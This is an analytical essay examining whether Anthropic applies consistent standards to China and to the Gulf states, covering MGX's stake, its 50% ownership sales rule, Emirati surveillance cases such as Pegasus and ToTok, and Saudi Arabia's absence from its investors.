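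Cloud companies may already be running Claude in the Gulf. A report carried by LexisNexis quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that the company uses its chips in the UAE to "provide access to" models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. That could mean either that Claude runs on machines in the UAE or that software there sends requests to Claude in another country. If copies of Claude are in the UAE, its government could in principle seize them, even though Anthropic has built nothing there. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their clouds, and all three can now bring chips into the UAE without a licence. A promise not to build Gulf data centres is therefore a weaker safeguard if Anthropic's partners remain free to run Claude in theirs.

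Anthropic's strongest penalty is to cut off a customer's access, which would hurt a ministry that had built its services around Claude. Anthropic has shown that it will refuse terms it dislikes, even from the Pentagon, and it would lose little revenue by cutting off an Emirati agency. But the agency could move to a downloaded model, which no developer can switch off, and run it on chips it no longer needs a licence to buy.

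## Does Anthropic judge China and the Gulf states by the same standard?

Anthropic treats China far more harshly than the UAE or Qatar. It refuses to sell Claude to Chinese companies and wants to keep advanced chips out of China, but it sells Claude in the Gulf and has sold shares to Gulf state funds. Anthropic's argument about the balance of power justifies most of this difference, because China is the only authoritarian state with a realistic chance of overtaking the United States in AI. Its argument about repression doesn't justify treating the UAE more leniently, because the UAE also uses technology to spy on its critics.

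### The Intercept's charge

In June 2026 The Intercept accused Anthropic of a double standard on authoritarianism. Anthropic's *2028* paper, published a few weeks earlier, had argued that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, but did not mention that Abu Dhabi's authoritarian government owned part of Anthropic through MGX. The Intercept pointed out that the UAE, like China, bans political parties and has no free press, and that damaging "national unity" in the UAE is punishable by life imprisonment or death. Anthropic declined to comment, and MGX did not respond.

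The article also says that Anthropic seldom acknowledges the stake in public. That is a little unfair, since Anthropic named MGX as a co-lead when it announced its Series G round, though people who read only the policy paper would not have known about the stake.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the investment makes Anthropic's case against authoritarianism look more like "a cynical policy position" than a sincere belief. Tokson supports limits on chip sales to China, but he thinks AI companies talk about national security because it encourages Washington to regulate them lightly.

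This motive doesn't fit Anthropic well. It backed state AI transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and in June 2026 Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models. A company that wanted light regulation would be unlikely to ask for that. Still, Anthropic could be sincere about China and regulation but apply its principles selectively in the Gulf.

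### China, the UAE and Qatar compared

Anthropic gives several reasons for worrying about China, and each may also apply to the two Gulf states. China's Freedom House score below is from the 2024 edition, and the Gulf states' scores are from the 2026 edition.

| | China | UAE | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House score (out of 100) | 9 | 18 | 25 |
| Surveillance of critics | Extensive, above all in Xinjiang | Extensive, with several well-documented cases | Fewer documented cases |
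| AI models | Close to the frontier | Capable, but well behind | Mainly Arabic-language models |
| Military position | Main rival of the US | Hosts American forces | Hosts the largest American base in the region |
| Economic ties to the US | Competitor, under strict chip controls | Major investor and chip buyer | Major investor |

China, the UAE and Qatar differ least in political accountability. Anthropic's *Policy*, a standing statement of its positions, says the company wants democracies to lead because "when governments answer to their people, there are checks" on how they use powerful technology. No national election can remove the rulers of any of the three countries. The UAE scores 9 points more than China but 63 fewer than the United States.

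**Surveillance.** China's record is by far the worst of the three. Anthropic's *2028* paper describes how security agencies in Xinjiang combine facial recognition, biometric data and intercepted communications. Outside researchers estimate that the authorities there have detained a million people or more, mostly Uyghurs and other Muslims.

But the UAE has done much of what Anthropic warns about. In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, received text messages with links that would have infected his phone with Pegasus, an Israeli company's spyware. He sent them to Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying, and it linked the attack to the Emirati government. In 2018 a court sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison for his online posts. The next year, Reuters revealed that former American intelligence officers had helped the UAE hack the phones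 of activists, journalists and foreign officials. Three of them later agreed to pay almost $1.7 million to settle US criminal charges.

The case most relevant to Anthropic is ToTok, a messaging app. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the Emirati government was using it for surveillance, and Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab connected the app to G42 and Sheikh Tahnoon a year later. A former G42 engineer told Wired that AI analysed every voice, video and text chat on ToTok for activity the government considered suspicious. This claim rests on one unnamed source, and G42 declined to comment to The Intercept. If it is true, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, who now chairs MGX, was involved in AI surveillance of private messages years before anyone had a model as good as Claude.

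In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a more powerful form of this surveillance, in which an AI reads billions of conversations and finds "pockets of disloyalty" before they can grow. He mentions China's surveillance of the Uyghurs as an early example, and could also have cited ToTok.

There is less public evidence about Qatar. In 2021 Qatar detained Malcolm Bidali, a Kenyan security guard who had blogged under a false name about its treatment of migrant workers. Detaining him was repression, but it is not evidence of an AI surveillance system like China's or the one the engineer described at ToTok. Critics who treat the Gulf states as a single case therefore make Qatar look somewhat worse than its record supports.

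**Frontier models.** The UAE has tried harder than most countries to build its own models. In September 2023, a government institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, trained on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. It was one of the best freely available models at the time, though well behind OpenAI's GPT-4. Two years later, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a much smaller model for mathematics and other reasoning. They built it on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba.

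The UAE therefore has engineers who can train and adapt useful models, but it has relied on other countries for chips and sometimes for the underlying model. Anthropic estimates that China's best developers are only months behind the American ones. This is the clearest difference between China and the Gulf, and it matters much more for military power than for surveillance.

**Military rivalry.** China's military plans to use AI to catch up with and eventually surpass the US military. Anthropic says it is already buying commercial Chinese AI and has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The UAE and Qatar host American forces, and Iran attacked both countries in 2026 partly for that reason. Neither could threaten the United States or its main allies militarily, even with much better AI.

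Both Gulf states have also invested heavily in the American economy. Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025) reports that QIA planned to invest $500 billion in the United States over ten years, nearly as much as its total assets at the time.

The UAE's commitment to the American side is recent. G42 used to buy equipment from Huawei, and a fund it controlled held shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. American officials worried that G42 would pass US technology on to China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out its Chinese hardware because it could not keep working with both sides. It sold its Chinese shareholdings early the next year, and that April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement supported by the US and UAE governments.

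G42's change of suppliers shows that American pressure can work, which somewhat supports dealing with the UAE instead of shunning it. It also shows that G42 switched for commercial reasons and might switch back if China offered better chips. The change doesn't help Emirati dissidents, because the government can keep watching the same people after replacing Huawei with Nvidia.

### The September 2025 ownership rule

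Anthropic's written rule about authoritarian ownership applies to customers, not investors. It announced the rule on 4 September 2025, two days after naming QIA as one of its shareholders. Anthropic already refused to serve customers in some regions, including China, but Chinese companies were getting around this through subsidiaries in other countries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of such a region, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those regions.

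Suppose two Chinese companies each own 30% of a software firm in Singapore. Together they own 60%, so the firm can't use Claude. A single Chinese company's 40% stake would not meet the 50% test on its own, but Anthropic could still refuse the firm if that stake gave the Chinese company control in practice, for example because the other shares were split among many small owners.

Indirect ownership is harder to work out. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a Hong Kong holding company, which owns 60% of the Singapore firm, the Chinese company's share of the firm's profits is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the firm. Anthropic did not say in its announcement which calculation it uses, though its stated concern with control suggests that it would refuse this customer too.

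Anthropic was willing to give up a substantial amount of revenue to keep Chinese companies out. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* notes that the rule also covers customers who reach Claude through cloud companies, and that it could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). A loss of $200 million would have been about 4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue that August, and is in the same range as the "hundreds of millions" that MGX was reportedly going to invest five months later. Anthropic also gains something from the rule, which makes it harder for Chinese developers to copy Claude.

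The 50% threshold offers little defence of Anthropic's Gulf investors, because it addresses a different risk. The rule concerns what a parent company could make a customer do with Claude, whereas the worry about MGX is that Anthropic might soften its views to keep an investor happy. A fund with 1% or 2% of Anthropic is far from controlling it, but can still have that effect.

Anthropic also seems unlikely to apply the same threshold to a Chinese investor. If a Chinese state fund had offered to buy 1% of the company in February 2026, with no board seat and no access to its technology, Anthropic would almost certainly have refused, though US officials might well have stopped the sale anyway. The small size of MGX's stake therefore can't be the whole reason Anthropic accepted it. Anthropic must also think the UAE differs from China in some way that matters.

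Anthropic's reasons for the ownership rule make that difference harder to find. It argues that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their leaders want. The law is less clear than this suggests, at least on reporting software flaws to the government. Jeffrey Ding finds in ChinAI that China's rules on such reporting leave it uncertain who has to comply. But the Communist Party has many other ways to pressure a company.

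Abu Dhabi's government hardly needs to pressure G42, because Sheikh Tahnoon, who runs the UAE's security policy, has also chaired the company. If Anthropic refuses Chinese companies because their government could make them work with its spies, it has at least as good a reason to refuse G42. Yet The Intercept found signs that G42 already uses Claude. The ownership rule can't prevent this, because it depends on where a company's owners are headquartered, and the UAE is on Anthropic's list of supported countries.

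That list, in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude AI*, shows that the company gives little weight to repression when it decides where to sell. It includes the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, as well as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, both of which Freedom House scores below China. The four governments in The Decoder's headline are among Washington's main adversaries. US sanctions leave Anthropic little choice about Iran and North Korea, but Anthropic itself chose to tighten the rules on Chinese-owned companies.

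There are good reasons to sell in repressive countries. An ordinary person in Turkmenistan may benefit more from Claude than someone in France, and cutting off a whole population would punish people for a government they did not choose. But both reasons apply equally to people in China. Anthropic's better reasons for treating China differently are that Chinese developers could use Claude to catch up and that China's armed forces threaten democracies.

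### If the standard is the balance of power

On one reading of Anthropic's argument, the company mainly fears that an authoritarian state will become more powerful than the democracies. If so, China differs from the Gulf states in kind, and Anthropic can treat them differently without inconsistency. The *2028* paper notes that China is the only country besides the US with strong, well-funded labs trying to build frontier models.

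Amodei's fear of a runaway lead supports this reading. He expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so a country that gets ahead may become impossible to catch. He wants to prevent an authoritarian country from reaching that point first, and the UAE is not a contender.

The same is true of his argument for buying time. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he proposes slowing autocracies by a few years so that democracies have more time to build AI carefully. Slowing a country buys time only if that country is close behind. If the UAE fell another three years behind, no American developer would feel any safer about delaying a model to test it.

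But on this reading, "authoritarian" is a misleading word for what worries Anthropic. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that being authoritarian is "an internal characteristic of countries" and does not make a country a threat to others. The essay is criticizing Amodei's view of China, but its argument helps Anthropic when applied to the Gulf, because it implies that the UAE's treatment of dissidents is little evidence of whether the UAE endangers anyone else.

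The objection goes too far as a general claim. A ruler who does not face voters or a free press can start a war with less resistance at home and hide preparations for it more easily, so regime type is one reason to worry about a powerful state. But if power is what makes a state dangerous, Anthropic would describe its position more accurately by saying that it fears a Chinese lead than by warning about authoritarian governments in general.

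### If the standard is repression

Anthropic has also made the broader argument, which is hard to confine to China. Amodei thinks that even if several countries had equally powerful AI and none could conquer the others, the result would still be a disaster, because each government could repress its own people so thoroughly that they could never overthrow it. He therefore wants to prevent AI-enabled autocracy even where it poses no threat of world conquest.

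That reasoning applies to the UAE as much as to China. Amodei goes further in the same essay and argues that some large-scale surveillance and propaganda with powerful AI should count as crimes against humanity. He also raises the stronger possibility that people can no longer accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. An investment fund that answers to an absolute monarchy is therefore an awkward shareholder for the company he runs.

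Anthropic's policy page also supports the broader reading. There, the company says it wants to limit authoritarian regimes' ability "to develop and deploy" advanced AI. If Anthropic cared only about who leads the race, "develop" would have been enough. A government that uses a model someone else built is deploying AI, and the Gulf states are likely to get most of their AI this way. On the same page, Anthropic says it is considering data centres in "other democratic countries", which is consistent with its refusal to build them in the Gulf.

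Even by this standard, China would deserve most of Anthropic's attention. The *2028* paper's stated reason for focusing on the Communist Party is about repression, since Anthropic thinks no other regime is as able to use frontier AI to entrench its rule. China also has about 1.4 billion people, while the UAE and Qatar together have roughly 14 million. If AI surveillance did equal harm to each person it affected, preventing it in China would avert about a hundred times as much harm. This is a good enough reason to write a long paper about China and leave out the Gulf.

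Anthropic's view that China is uniquely important does not explain the rest of its conduct. A human rights group might work almost entirely on China and publish nothing about the UAE, but its supporters would still be shocked if it took money from Abu Dhabi. Choosing the most important problem to work on is different from deciding whom to do business with, and Anthropic's statements about China mostly address the choice of problem.

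Anthropic's sales to Gulf customers are probably a bigger problem than the shares held by Gulf investors. MGX's profits add little to what Abu Dhabi can spend on surveillance, because the emirate was already rich. Access to Claude could help an Emirati security agency directly if Anthropic failed to notice what the agency was doing. Most critics have focused on the investment, perhaps because the sums are so large, but Anthropic's rules for customers show the difference in treatment more clearly. A Chinese-owned toy company can't use Claude to write its advertisements, while G42, with its reported links to ToTok, apparently can use Claude.

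Ding's criticism of the *2028* paper makes this comparison worse for Anthropic. The paper warns that Chinese technology has helped autocrats abroad stifle dissent. Ding quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who argue that Chinese internet technology should not be expected to increase digital repression by governments that are not already authoritarian.

That leaves open whether such technology strengthens repression under governments that are already authoritarian. The UAE's government is authoritarian, so American AI could strengthen repression there just as Chinese AI could. Anthropic would have to rely on its usage policy to prevent that, and a Chinese supplier would probably have no such policy.

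Anthropic's conduct fits a standard based on hostility to the United States much better than one based on repression. It bars customers from hostile countries but accepts customers and investors from friendly countries that are repressive. Its public writing uses both arguments, but the one about repression is more moving, which is partly why readers feel misled when they learn about MGX.

### Saudi Arabia

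Neither standard fully explains why Anthropic refused Saudi money in 2024. Saudi Arabia is an American security partner with no frontier AI developer, so it posed no more danger to the balance of power than the UAE did. Anthropic does not seem to have published a principle that would exclude a Saudi fund but admit an Emirati one.

A standard based on repression comes closer to matching Anthropic's decisions. Freedom House's 2024 edition gave Saudi Arabia 8 points out of 100, China 9 and the UAE 18. A cutoff between 9 and 18 would have led Anthropic to refuse Saudi Arabia and China and accept the UAE and Qatar. But nobody at Anthropic is known to have proposed such a cutoff, and the reported reason for refusing Saudi money was national security, not human rights.

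The executives may have been thinking of Saudi Arabia's reputation. US intelligence concluded in 2021 that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund, had approved the operation in which Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. An American company could reasonably object to having him as an indirect shareholder. But that would be a judgement about one ruler, and the hacking cases linked to Sheikh Tahnoon seem to call for a similar judgement about MGX.

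Semafor gave a different account of the early policy in June 2026, reporting that Anthropic had first ruled out money from the whole region, on moral as well as national security grounds, and then changed its mind. If so, Anthropic gave up a fairly clear principle. But the Mubadala-linked purchase of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024 makes it doubtful that the company ever applied such a principle to the UAE.

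Saudi Arabia still has no publicly known stake in Anthropic. Its AI company, HUMAIN, invested in Anthropic's competitor xAI, as Arab News' *PIF's Humain invests $3bn in Elon Musk's xAI prior to SpaceX acquisition* (2026) reports. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists HUMAIN's partners as of September 2026, including Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and xAI, but not Anthropic. Anthropic may still be refusing Saudi investment, but HUMAIN may never have asked to invest, or may have preferred xAI.

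The reported parts of the July 2025 memo name the UAE and Qatar as the states Anthropic would approach, but not Saudi Arabia. This is the best evidence that Anthropic continued to exclude Saudi investors after the FTX sale. The exclusion never applied to customers, since Anthropic sells Claude in Saudi Arabia. Anthropic can no longer stop a Saudi fund from buying ordinary shares now that its stock is publicly listed.
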